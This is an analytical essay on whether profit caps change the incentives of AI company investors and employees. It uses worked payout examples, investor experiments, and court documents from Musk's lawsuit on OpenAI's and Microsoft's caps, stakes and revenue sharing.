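The directors of a public company know that a bidder could take it over and run it more ruthlessly, so they choose the ruthless strategy first. They may also believe that the law requires it. Hart and Zingales call the gradual result "amoral drift". A profit cap could limit what a bidder offers shareholders to abandon their principles, because nobody has a financial reason to pay more for a capped stake than the most it can return.

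Unlike a public company with thousands of small shareholders, an AI startup may have a large investor who can threaten to withhold the next round of funding. That investor can hardly feel that the decision is out of their hands, though one engineer among hundreds may. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that the main pressure at OpenAI and Anthropic comes from what it calls "superstakeholders", such as scarce employees and technology suppliers with a share of future profits. It concludes that companies need to consider everyone who holds equity, not only conventional shareholders.

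Experiments with investors give Hart and Zingales only partial support. In *The Moral Preferences of Investors* (2025), Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues auctioned shares in companies that gave money to charity or took it away. Participants offered about 70 cents more for a share when the company gave an extra dollar per share. They offered just as much when the company would donate whether or not they bought the share, so their bids depended little on whether they were responsible for the outcome. They seemed to want to own companies that behaved well. An investor like that may sell to someone less scrupulous instead of trying to stop a dangerous launch.

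The participants in that experiment paid more to avoid greater harm. But in *Do Investors Care about Impact?* (2023), Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues found that experienced investors would pay extra for a fund that reduced carbon emissions, yet not significantly more for one that reduced them ten times as much. The difference may be that people can easily compare one dollar with two, but have little intuition for a tonne of carbon dioxide. The dangers of an AI model are even harder to measure. An investor's *h* may therefore be about the same for a moderate risk and a catastrophic one.

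### Evidence from companies

Studies of real companies involve much larger sums, but less control over other factors. In *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (2015), Wowak, Mannor and Wowak found that companies whose chief executives received more pay in stock options had more product recalls. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, so an executive can make a great deal of money if the share price rises but loses only the option's value if it falls. This encourages risk-taking, and because a profit cap removes the highest gains, the study suggests that a cap might make executives more careful.

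However, boards don't grant options at random. A company that plans to launch many new products quickly may offer a lot of options to attract a bold chief executive, and it would probably have more recalls however it paid that person. A recall can also be a sign of care, since a careless company might leave the same product on sale.

Studies of nonprofits face similar difficulties. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies comparing the two. All the statistically significant differences favoured the nonprofits in 40 studies and the for-profit homes in three. The rest had mixed or insignificant results. This fits Glaeser and Shleifer's prediction that people who can't take profits home will provide better quality.

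Nonprofit nursing homes may provide better care because they have richer patients, more donations or managers who chose the job out of concern for the elderly, and not because their profits are limited. Even if the limit is the cause, a profit cap that affects only very large gains may not have the same effect.

### From $50 to $50 million

No experiment has offered people millions of dollars to harm others, and it would be hard to get permission for one. Kajackaite and Gneezy offered at most $50 and wondered what would happen at $500. A $50 million stake is a million times their top prize.

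One study of generosity suggests how *h* might change with larger sums. In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, people entered a lottery for a prize of 5, 100 or 1,000 and promised a share to charity before they knew whether they had won. With larger prizes, they promised more money but a smaller fraction of the prize. Those playing for 1,000, about a month's salary for people their age, still promised roughly 20%. If *h* behaves the same way, it rises with the stake but more slowly than the temptation does, so a large enough gain will exceed it. Participants made their promises before they had any money to give up, much as early investors accept a cap when the company is worth little.

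The experiments give some reason to think that a cap could make certain holders more careful, mainly when the harm has a clear victim and nobody is likely to discover who was responsible. They don't suggest that behaviour would improve steadily with each million dollars a cap removes. In *Golden Balls*, larger jackpots changed behaviour while the sums were small but made little difference beyond that. If AI investors are similar, cutting a possible gain from $1 billion to $100 million might change nothing, because both are enormous. The cap would have to reduce the possible gain to a sum the holder no longer considered large.

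## How low must a cap be to change a decision?

The holder in the product-launch example knew what the stake would be worth with and without the launch, but real holders have to guess. A startup may fail, sell for a modest sum or become one of the most valuable companies in the world. A cap that would bind only in very unlikely outcomes can still matter, because those outcomes may account for most of the money an investor hopes to make.

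### A one-in-a-hundred chance

Suppose an investor puts $10 million into a startup under a 100-times cap, so the most they can receive is $1 billion. They think there is a 90% chance that the stake will end up worthless, a 9% chance that it will be worth $100 million, and a 1% chance that it will be worth $5 billion. The expected payout is the average of these outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

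without the cap: 9% × $100 million + 1% × $5 billion = $59 million

with the cap: 9% × $100 million + 1% × $1 billion = $19 million

The cap removes about two-thirds of the expected payout, even though there is a 99% chance it will cost the investor nothing. Venture capitalists rely on rare, enormous successes, so they have good reason to notice a limit that applies only to those.

Whether the cap changes a particular decision depends on which outcomes would bring the extra money. Suppose the startup could sell its users' personal data, and that this would add $1 million to the investor's stake in every outcome, even failure. The sale is worth $1 million to the investor without the cap and $990,000 with it. The cap removes only 1% of the incentive because the investor loses the gain only in the one case in a hundred where the stake is already above the limit.

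Now suppose the startup could release a product before testing it properly, and that this would raise the chance of the $5 billion outcome from 1% to 2% and lower the chance of failure from 90% to 89%. Without a cap, the early release adds $50 million to the investor's expected payout. Under the 100-times cap it adds $10 million, so the cap has removed 80% of the incentive. Lower caps remove more:

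| Cap | Expected payout without early release | Gain from early release |
|---|---|---|
| None | $59 million | $50 million |
| 100 times ($1 billion) | $19 million | $10 million |
| 20 times ($200 million) | $11 million | $2 million |
| 10 times ($100 million) | $10 million | $1 million |

The investor opposes the release if the gain is smaller than *h*, the most they would give up to prevent the harm. For caps between $100 million and $5 billion, the gain in this example is 1% of the cap. An investor with an *h* of $20 million will therefore oppose the release under any cap below $2 billion, or 200 times the investment. If *h* is $5 million, the cap has to be below 50 times the investment. If *h* is $1 million, the cap has to be about ten times the investment. At that level, the investor expects to get back only the $10 million they put in, so they have no financial reason to invest.

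A high cap can change the decision of an investor or employee with a fairly strong conscience if they are gambling on enormous success, but even a much lower cap may not change a decision to harm people for a steady, modest profit.

These calculations treat a 1% chance of $1 billion as equal to a certain $10 million. That is reasonable for a fund with many investments, but an engineer has only one employer. She may ignore a 1% chance of a fortune when she decides how carefully to work. Or she may feel that money beyond $100 million would make little difference to her life, so losing the largest payouts would matter much less to her than the calculations imply.

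### What OpenAI's caps were

The only cap OpenAI published in 2019 was 100 times the investment, for its first round of investors. TechCrunch pointed out at the time that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap applied, and reported concern that the company was "limited" in name only. It suggested that a cap of ten or 20 times might have achieved many of the same goals. In the example above, a 20-times cap discourages the early release much more, but leaves the investor expecting only $11 million back on $10 million.

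OpenAI negotiated later investors' caps privately and didn't publish most of them. Altman reportedly said in 2021 that caps for new investors were down to single-digit multiples of their investment. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, called the size of OpenAI's cap "not transparent" in its AI Safety Index.

Much of what is now public came out through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued them for allegedly abandoning the nonprofit mission he had helped to fund. The jury ruled against him in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026), but the case had already revealed thousands of pages of internal documents. Some of the figures come from filings by Musk's lawyers, who wanted to show how generous OpenAI had been to its investors.

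| Holder | Contribution | Initial cap | Multiple | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-round investors | Various | Various | 100 | OpenAI's announcement |
| University of Michigan | $20 million | $2 billion | 100 | Court documents |
| Microsoft, 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 | Filing by Musk's lawyers |
| Microsoft, 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 | Filing by Musk's lawyers |
| Microsoft, 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 | Filing by Musk's lawyers |
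| OpenAI's nonprofit | Technology valued at $60.8 million | $6.08 billion | 100 | Trial testimony |
| Employees, as a group | Work | $150 billion | None | Unofficial digest of court papers |

The Microsoft figures come from *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), a journalist's selection from the documents. According to the filing Heath quotes, OpenAI left the 20-times cap out of its 2019 announcement at Microsoft's request. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court papers, Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of all the money OpenAI LP's partners had contributed. The well-known 100-times cap therefore applied to at most 15% of that money.

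According to the documents, Altman told Microsoft in November 2018, before the company existed, that investors' returns would stop at $500 billion and that the nonprofit would receive the rest. Microsoft signed a contract the following year that limited its own return to $20 billion.

The contracts called each holder's limit a "target redemption amount". According to The EduLedger, Michigan's was $2 billion, 100 times the $20 million the university paid. The market value of a stake can be higher or lower than this limit, although The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI* described Michigan's stake as "now worth" $2 billion.

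The employee entry is the least certain in the table. OpenAI's 2019 announcement gave no figure for employees. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an anonymous online digest of the court papers, lists a target redemption amount of $150 billion for the company through which staff held their stakes. That would be a limit for the whole group as of January 2023, and how it translated into a limit for each engineer is not public.

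The $150 billion does fit with the total. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports testimony for Musk by David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School. He said that OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay everyone up to their limits under the 2023 agreement. Microsoft, the employees and the nonprofit would account for about $248 billion of that, leaving $27 billion for other investors. Musk's lawyers used a slightly lower total of $261 billion. The nonprofit's share was only about 2% until OpenAI had paid these sums, and the public would receive the excess promised by the cap only after that.

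### The yearly increase

In 2023 *The Information* and *The Economist* reported that OpenAI's caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not announced this, so it long remained a rumour to outsiders. Evidence at the trial later confirmed the increase for Microsoft's cap. A footnote in an internal Microsoft memo described it, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, confirmed the memo's figures on the witness stand, according to GeekWire.

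The scope of the increase is less clear. In their filing, Musk's lawyers mentioned it only in connection with Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. At the trial, one of them applied it to everything Microsoft was owed, and Schizer spoke of increases for investors in general. Nobody seems to have established publicly whether employees' caps rose too.

The difference is large because the increases compound. Four annual increases of 20% slightly more than double a cap, and ten make it about six times as large, so a six-times cap would become a 37-times cap. If a holder's stake is below the cap and grows by less than 20% a year, it will never reach the cap. This would be true of a stake that starts at half the cap and grows by 15% a year.

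### Was $92 billion the cap?

The memo with the footnote dates from January 2023, when Microsoft was about to invest the $10 billion. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told its board that the company stood to receive $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, or about seven times its money. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) presented this figure as a goal, while GeekWire presented it as a projection.

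The memo's $92 billion figure was the most that Microsoft could receive before any yearly increases, not an estimate of what it would probably receive. Microsoft's three limits of $20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion add up to exactly that amount, and Luciano-Adams reports that the memo used the contractual term "target redemption amount". When Musk's lawyer remarked that the return was "not bad", Nadella replied that the lawyer should also write down "zero" or "negative", since Microsoft could have lost everything.

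In October 2025 Microsoft exchanged its capped interest for ordinary shares. OpenAI put the new stake at roughly 27% of the company and valued it at about $135 billion. By May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, which would make 27% worth $230 billion. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that the company raised money in November at a price that would make 27% worth about $338 billion. Microsoft's percentage will have fallen somewhat as OpenAI sold shares to new investors.

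Two yearly increases would have raised the $92 billion to about $132 billion by 2026, or to $118 billion if they applied only to the most recent investment. At the November valuation, Microsoft's shares are worth more than twice either figure. Microsoft received these shares in exchange for its old contract, so their value is not exactly what the contract would have paid without a cap. But the gap is so wide that the cap would very probably have cost Microsoft a lot of money.

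### Too high to matter, or starting to bind?

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, shared the doubts of people who thought the caps were too high to matter. On 14 July 2019, shortly before Microsoft announced its first investment in OpenAI, she wrote to Nadella and other executives that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies", presumably meaning their market value. She was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She also expected Microsoft to earn far more from selling cloud computing to OpenAI than from the investment.

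Hood's comparison shows that the cap was unlikely to bind, but such a cap can still matter. In the example of the $10 million investment, a cap with a 1% chance of binding removed two-thirds of the expected payout. That loss affects holders' decisions only if they calculate it or at least have some sense of its size. Hood, whose job at Microsoft was to think about returns, didn't regard the cap as much of a constraint, which is good evidence that it had little influence on OpenAI's largest investor in 2019.

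OpenAI remained far from reaching the caps over the next few years. In 2022, according to Musk's lawyers, Microsoft told Altman that OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to secure the next $10 billion. Mira Murati, a senior OpenAI executive, testified that Altman had told her the same, and OpenAI enlarged its sales team in response. Microsoft's cap was then $32 billion, so it could expect to keep its full share of any profit from $100 million in sales. The cap therefore gave Microsoft no reason to demand less revenue.

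Employees were not close to their limit either. When Microsoft prepared to hire OpenAI's staff during the dispute over Altman's firing in November 2023, OpenAI's chief operating officer estimated that paying them for their equity would cost $29 billion, including about $4 billion for Sutskever's. If the reported group limit of $150 billion is right, their stakes would have had to become about five times as valuable before the cap reduced their returns. This makes the dispute an even poorer test of profit caps, because the employees who threatened to leave could still have gained much more without reaching the cap.

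By 2026, employees held about 25% of OpenAI, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*, a report on a co-founder's testimony at the trial. At the May valuation, their stakes were worth $213 billion, well above their $150 billion limit. If that limit had also risen by 20% twice, however, it would have been $216 billion, slightly more than the stakes were worth. At the November valuation, their stakes would exceed either limit.

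Early investors probably passed their caps sooner. Someone who bought a stake when a company was worth $3 billion reaches 100 times their money when it is worth $300 billion, provided it issues no new shares. If new shares halve their percentage, they reach it at $600 billion. Investors also reportedly pressed OpenAI to remove the caps, which it did in 2025. They would have had little reason to care about the caps if they never expected to reach them.

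The two views mostly apply to different years. The caps were probably too high to influence many decisions between 2019 and 2023, but by 2026 they would have taken large sums from many holders. Holders who expected this had some reason to behave differently shortly before the caps ended, but they may equally have expected the caps to end.

### Why it is hard to set a cap years ahead

An early investor needs a high cap because the company will probably fail. If a stake either reaches its cap or becomes worthless, the investor breaks even on average when the chance of reaching the cap is one divided by the cap's multiple of the investment. That chance is 1% for a cap of 100 times the investment, 5% for 20 times, and about 17% for six times. OpenAI justified its first caps in roughly this way, calling them "commensurate with the risks in front of us".

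If the company then succeeds, the same cap has a much larger effect. Suppose that after several good years, the investor with the $1 billion limit has a 50% chance of the $5 billion outcome, up from 1%. The cap now removes half of the incentive to sell users' data instead of 1%, though the contract has not changed. A founder who wanted the cap to have this effect from the beginning would have had to set it so low that nobody would have invested.

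A lower multiple for later investors doesn't necessarily take effect at a lower company value. If no new shares are issued, an investor reaches the cap when the company's value equals the multiple times its value when they invested. An investor with a 100-times cap who bought in at $1 billion reaches it when the company is worth $100 billion. One with a six-times cap who bought in at $20 billion doesn't reach it until the company is worth $120 billion.

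A fixed cap also allows a lower annual return the longer investors wait for their money. Six times the investment is a return of 43% a year if paid after five years, but about 9% a year if paid after 20. Holders who expect to reach the cap therefore have a reason to want their money quickly, which is awkward for a company that may need to delay a product for safety. Raising the cap each year makes them more willing to wait, but the cap may then rise so high that their returns never reach it.

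Choosing a rate is also difficult. The value OpenAI put on Microsoft's stake in October 2025 implies that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. About a year later, its reported valuation was two and a half times as high. An increase of 20% a year would lag far behind that growth, but it would be far too fast for a company whose growth had stalled.

A company can use what it has learned to set caps for new investors and employees, as OpenAI did when it gave Microsoft a lower multiple in 2021 than in 2019. But it can't lower an existing holder's cap without that holder's agreement, and a holder whose stake is approaching the limit has a strong reason to refuse.

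## Do the people who are capped care mainly about the money?

A cap at exactly the right level still has no effect on a holder who wants something other than money from the company. The rule for the holder's decision counts only the payout from the stake. Suppose the launch also brings the holder some other benefit, worth *B* to them. They now support it if:

min(*S₁*, *C*) − min(*S₀*, *C*) + *B* > *h*

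In the earlier example, the holder opposed the launch because a $60 million cap reduced their gain from it to $10 million, less than the *h* of $20 million. But if the launch also gave the holder's own business early use of a technology, worth $15 million (*B*), the total benefit would be $25 million and the holder would support it. Lowering the cap to $50 million would remove the financial gain, and the holder would oppose the launch. If *B* were $25 million, no cap would be low enough to make the holder oppose it.

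One of Weiss's main reasons for doubting profit caps is that AI startups depend heavily on large technology companies, which often invest for reasons other than the return.

### What corporate investors want

A venture fund invests to make money. Companies that invest in startups usually have strategic aims as well, according to the OECD's *What is corporate venture capital and why does it matter?* (2026). Weiss lists early access to a startup's technology and staff, growth in markets for the investor's own products, and the chance to learn about a field before entering it in earnest. Siegler argues in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (2026) that the technology giants' stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic also protect them in case their own AI work falls behind, and counter similar deals by their rivals.

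Ma found in *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* that companies often open venture arms after their own innovation declines and close them once it recovers. Some don't want the startup itself. In 2024 Amazon, Google and Microsoft reportedly hired the employees of Adept AI, Character.AI and Inflection, respectively, and licensed the startups' technology instead of buying them. Weiss thinks these deals hint at what large companies hope to get when they invest.

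The best-known survey on the subject is by Ilya Strebulaev and Amanda Wang of Stanford, who interviewed senior staff at the venture arms of large American companies. Weiss reports that only 11% of 79 venture arms put financial goals ahead of strategic ones. *Organizational Structure and Decision-Making in Corporate Venture Capital* (Wang, 2021) gives the number of venture arms as 74, which was 78% of those active at S&P 500 companies. One interviewee's finance chief didn't want the investments tracked financially and planned to write each one off as a research expense the day the deal closed. Only 15% of interviewees received a share of the profits (*A Peek Inside the Hidden, Messy World of Corporate Venture Capital*, Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2022). Most of them would therefore lose little personally if a cap reduced their employer's return.

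The other 89% did not necessarily ignore money. In Strebulaev's *Corporate Venture Capital* (2022), 25% of the same group named financial returns as a main objective, 37% named supporting existing businesses and 50% named developing new ones. A survey by the trade publication Global Corporate Venturing (2018) found that 10% prioritised financial returns and 35% strategic ones, while 55% wanted a mix. In Global Corporate Venturing (2022), half of the respondents rated financial returns a top priority. Google's venture arm, GV, said in 2019 that it invested only for financial returns, though Global Corporate Venturing's *Profiles of two CVCs a decade after formation* calls it a clear outlier. A cap should affect an investor like GV about as much as it affects an ordinary venture fund.

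Corporate investors take part in most of the largest AI deals. The 2023 figure below comes from Weiss, the two figures for American AI startups come from PitchBook's *Meta’s $10B bet on Scale AI highlights a trend*, and the latest figure comes from PitchBook and NVCA's *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026).

| Period | Startups | Share of money raised in deals with a corporate investor |
|---|---|---|
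| 2022 | American AI | 54.3% |
| 2023, to mid-October | Generative AI worldwide | 89.7% |
| 2025, part of the year | American AI | 74.7% |
| First half of 2026 | American, all industries | 82.6% |

The rows cover different markets, so they don't show a trend. They also overstate how much the corporations paid. If Nvidia puts $50 million into a $1 billion round, the whole $1 billion counts. In the first half of 2026, corporate investors took part in only 21.1% of American venture deals, the lowest share in a decade. Most startups raise money without a strategic investor, so Weiss's objection applies mainly to the few AI companies that raise enormous sums, which are also the companies whose mistakes could do the most harm.

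### Microsoft's reasons for backing OpenAI

Surveys of venture arms may not reveal much about a $10 billion investment that a chief executive negotiates personally. The evidence on Microsoft is better because Musk's lawsuit made the company's internal emails public.

Microsoft supported OpenAI before it could earn any return from doing so. In 2016, when OpenAI was purely a nonprofit, Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a donation of computing power from Microsoft worth $50 million over three years. An internal presentation listed the benefits Microsoft expected, including a reputation for "thought leadership" in AI and new customers for its cloud service, according to GeekWire. But when OpenAI asked for far more computing power in 2017, a Microsoft executive replied that he wouldn't "take a complete bath" to provide it, and Microsoft declined.

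Two years later, in June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote in an email that he had become "very, very worried" when he studied how far ahead Google was in training AI models. Nadella forwarded the email to Hood, the finance chief, to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. That month Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve the first $1 billion. According to GeekWire, they warned in a memo that Microsoft had "gaps in experience and talent" that would make it slow and risky to build its own programme. Scott also wanted a customer whose needs would help Microsoft's engineers work out what kind of computing infrastructure to build. Google could already learn this from training its own advanced models.

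By April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, Nadella was worried about OpenAI too. He wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for its personal computer's operating system in the 1980s, and Microsoft later became the more valuable company. Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and needed access to what OpenAI invented, according to GeekWire.

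A cap on Microsoft's payout eased neither of these worries. If Google was ahead, Microsoft had a reason to want better models from OpenAI quickly, whether or not its return was capped at $20 billion.

Still, Microsoft did care about the return. Altman wrote to its executives in 2021 that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can", which suggests he thought money would persuade them. The board memo of January 2023 set out the $92 billion that Microsoft could receive. When the companies replaced the capped interest with shares in 2025, they argued over what OpenAI was worth. Musk's lawyers chose many of the public documents, and they had no reason to play down Microsoft's interest in money because they were trying to show that it had profited from OpenAI's broken promises. The reasons Scott and Nadella gave for investing were nevertheless mostly about competition.

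### Venture funds

A cap should influence venture funds the most. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they focus "squarely on financial returns", and their managers normally keep a share of the profits. They depend on the very large gains that a cap cuts off, since only about 5% of venture investments become runaway successes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Steer Clear of Corporate Venture Capital Pitfalls*. In mid-2026 PitchBook and NVCA expected the stock-market listings of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI to generate more value than all exits by American venture-backed companies since 2000. If they are right, a fund with a low cap on its stakes in those three companies would miss most of the gains from a generation of startups.

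*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that the same dependence on rare successes gives funds a reason to push startups towards risky strategies. A fund with twenty investments can absorb the loss of one startup that gambles on an early release, but the public has no such protection if the product is dangerous. A binding cap reduces what the fund stands to gain from the gamble.

But a cap can make fund managers careful only if they would give up a moderate return to prevent harm. It isn't clear how many would, since they invest mostly other people's money and may feel they have no right to be generous with it.

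OpenAI's cap was a poor test of how caps affect venture funds, because they supplied little of the capital. At one point Microsoft had contributed 98% of the money invested in OpenAI's for-profit company, one of its executives testified. Well-known funds such as Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz bought their stakes from employees. So the cap applied mainly to a strategic investor and OpenAI's own staff.

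### Employees and suppliers

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that, of all its equity holders, OpenAI had most reason to worry about its engineers and suppliers. Paying these groups partly in equity saves a startup cash, but it also changes what they want.

An engineer on a salary has a reason to prefer a stable company, because she could lose her job if a gamble fails but would earn nothing extra if it succeeds. A supplier waiting for payment is in a similar position. Equity gives them a share of the gains, which makes a risky strategy more attractive. AI engineers have particularly little to fear from failure because other companies are eager to hire them.

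They also have more power than ordinary shareholders. An unhappy shareholder can sell, sue or vote, but OpenAI's structure left little room for suing or voting. Engineers can stop working, and Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. The chapter concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic shielded their boards from shareholders, who were the weaker threat.

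Its remedies are aimed at the same people but don't include a lower cap. One is to give staff more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. Unlike a cap, this would reward care directly. But someone would have to measure safety, and companies usually settle such awards after about three years, while some of the dangers may take decades to appear.

The argument about power is convincing, but the one about motives needs evidence. Equity gives an engineer a reason to want more profit, but she may care more about her research or her colleagues. The chapter's main example is the attempt to fire Altman in November 2023, and its explanation of those events is explicitly speculative.

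### Why did OpenAI's staff threaten to leave?

The employees had a great deal of money at stake that month. OpenAI was arranging a secondary sale in which Thrive Capital would buy shares from staff, who had had few earlier chances to sell. The price valued the company at about $80 billion, up from $29 billion earlier in the year. An employee whose stake had been worth $1 million at the old price could expect about $2.8 million. After the board fired Altman, buyers began to pull out. Bringing him back was the most obvious way to rescue the sale, which went ahead in early 2024.

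Moving to Microsoft might have protected the money too. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had put the cost of taking on the team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. That offer made it less risky for staff to threaten to leave, so the threat is a poor measure of their loyalty. People who cared only about money could have signed the letter as readily as Altman's devoted supporters.

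The first resignations are better evidence of loyalty. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quit within hours of Altman's removal. By that night Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers had also resigned, two days before Microsoft publicly offered jobs to Altman's team. That weekend, Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman "expressing loyalty to them". But those who left early were among the most sought-after people in the industry and could be confident that another employer would pay them well.

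Other employees may have believed that the board was wrong. Its only public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Some of the concerns about his honesty became public much later. Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, testified in May 2026 that Altman had once told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. She said he had not been telling the truth (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). An employee who knew nothing of such incidents could have signed the letter out of concern for the company's mission. Once most colleagues had signed, others may have found it awkward to refuse.

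One way to separate these motives would be to check whether people with larger stakes were more likely to sign. But almost everyone signed, so there were very few non-signers to compare with those who did.

Even if money was the main motive, a cap would have had only a limited effect. If the employee with the $2.8 million stake had been capped at $1.5 million and thought the company would collapse without Altman, the cap would have cut what they gained from his return by nearly half, but $1.5 million is still a strong reason to sign. A cap limits how much richer holders can become, but gives much less protection against pressure from people who are afraid of losing what they already have.

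### Status, power and winning

Altman had no equity in OpenAI, so the cap could not change his incentives. Some directors still didn't consider him cautious about releasing products. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, two board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of it from Twitter. McCauley later called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Altman described ChatGPT as a research preview of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He could not have been motivated by a larger payout from shares he didn't own, though he may have expected to receive some later or to benefit through other companies.

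Rivalry is one motive that doesn't depend on shares, since a researcher who wants to be first to a discovery wants it just as much with a capped stake. The boom in generative AI might have arrived later without the intense competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026). Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which has no profit cap, and each company has an obvious reason to keep the other from getting ahead.

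Some people want control. OpenAI says Musk agreed in 2017 that it needed a for-profit structure, and that talks broke down because it refused to give him full control. OpenAI gave this account while defending itself against his lawsuit, and Musk disputes its version of the company's origins. Still, a very rich founder may value the power to direct a technology more than another billion dollars.

Belief in the mission is harder to classify because it can make people either more careful or less. An engineer who joined an AI company to make the technology safe may resist a hasty release, but she may support it if she believes her employer is more responsible than its rivals and wants to stop them from taking the lead. A cap could increase the share of employees who believe in the mission, because those who care most about money will look for work elsewhere. The remaining employees might be more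 conscientious on average, but the cap would have less influence on their daily work.

### Whom to cap

This suggests that a company hoping to change behaviour should concentrate its caps on venture funds and on founders and employees with large stakes. Employees are more important to cap if they can shut the company down by leaving. Capping only outside investors would leave employees with as much to gain as before.

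A cap on a strategic investor's returns still determines how much money eventually goes to the nonprofit, but a company that wants to reduce the investor's influence also has to limit the strategic benefits. Under OpenAI's earlier contracts with Microsoft, if OpenAI's board had declared that the company had achieved AGI, Microsoft would have had no access to later models, and it wanted the technology at least as much as the payout.

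The limit was flawed because it applied only after AGI, so Microsoft still had every reason to want better models quickly before then, and because it gave Microsoft a reason to dispute any declaration that AGI had been reached. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would have to confirm that OpenAI had reached AGI, and they extended Microsoft's rights to the technology until 2032 whatever the panel decided. They removed the cut-off in 2026. From 2019 Microsoft also had an effective veto over major changes to OpenAI's structure. The veto came from the size of its contribution and not from how much it could earn, so a lower cap would have left it in place. A Microsoft executive testified that the company had never rejected a request, but OpenAI needed its approval to abolish the caps.

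## Can capped holders make their money another way?

A profit cap doesn't limit what a holder earns by selling to the company, building products on its technology or working for it. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, supplied its cloud computing and sold software based on its models, but the cap applied only to the investment.

In the rule for the holder's decision, *B* can also stand for money made outside the stake. In the product-launch example with the $60 million cap, the holder will support the launch after all if it brings their own business more than $10 million in profit.

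### Selling computing power

AI companies need enormous numbers of servers, and the firms that rent servers to them are often investors too. A popular new product needs more servers, so its launch raises the supplier's sales as well as the value of the supplier's stake. If the startup orders an extra $100 million of computing and the supplier keeps 20% of that as profit, the supplier earns $20 million from the launch even if its stake has already reached the cap.

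A binding cap can even make these sales more attractive. Suppose the supplier owns 27% of the startup and could persuade it to buy $100 million of computing it doesn't need, at a fair price. The supplier would make a $20 million profit on the sale, but the startup would be worth $100 million less. Without a cap, the supplier would lose $27 million on its stake, so it would have no reason to push for the sale. If the value of its stake is far above the cap, the nonprofit bears that loss instead and the supplier is $20 million better off.

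Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, $1 billion in 2019, came with the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, according to GeekWire. Any part of that money that OpenAI spent on cloud services therefore went back to Microsoft as sales.

In 2019, Hood forecast that Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, would bring in far more than the capped return if OpenAI succeeded. That forecast can now be checked against several figures.

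| Period | Microsoft's revenue | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| To March 2025 | About $9.5 billion | Direct revenue from the partnership |
| 2023 to 2025 | More than $30 billion | Server rentals, revenue sharing and sales of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant |
| Year to June 2026 | $24.1 billion | Commercial deals with OpenAI, including revenue sharing |
| July to September 2026 | $10 billion | Revenue from OpenAI |

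Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, gave the $9.5 billion figure at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. GeekWire reported it along with the news site *The Information*'s estimate of more than $30 billion. The most recent figure is from *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026), which reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft more revenue that quarter than Xbox did. The rows can't be added up because they overlap and count different things.

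Hood's forecast looks good so far. The last two rows don't overlap and total about $34 billion over 15 months, more than Microsoft's limit on its first two investments combined. At $10 billion a quarter, Microsoft would need a little over two years to take in $92 billion, the most its capped stakes could have paid before any yearly increases. OpenAI has also committed to spend $250 billion on Azure.

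But a payout from a stake is nearly all profit once the investor has recovered its money, while cloud revenue has to pay for data centres and electricity. Wetter put Microsoft's total spending related to OpenAI, including its investment commitments, at "upwards of $100 billion" by June 2026. That is far more than Microsoft had collected by then, though the data centres will last for years and can serve other customers. If Microsoft keeps 20% of the $250 billion as profit, it will make $50 billion, a little over half of the $92 billion limit.

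Heavy spending on data centres may strengthen a supplier's incentive to push for growth. Once Microsoft has paid for servers, it loses money if they sit idle, and a large part of any extra sale is profit. A delayed launch could therefore be very expensive for such a supplier, whatever its stake is worth.

### Revenue sharing and licences

Under a revenue-sharing agreement, a company pays its partner a percentage of sales. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20%, according to Quartz (2026), so an extra $1 billion in sales brings Microsoft $200 million, even if OpenAI loses money on those sales. A partner paid from revenue therefore has much less reason than a shareholder to worry about unprofitable growth.

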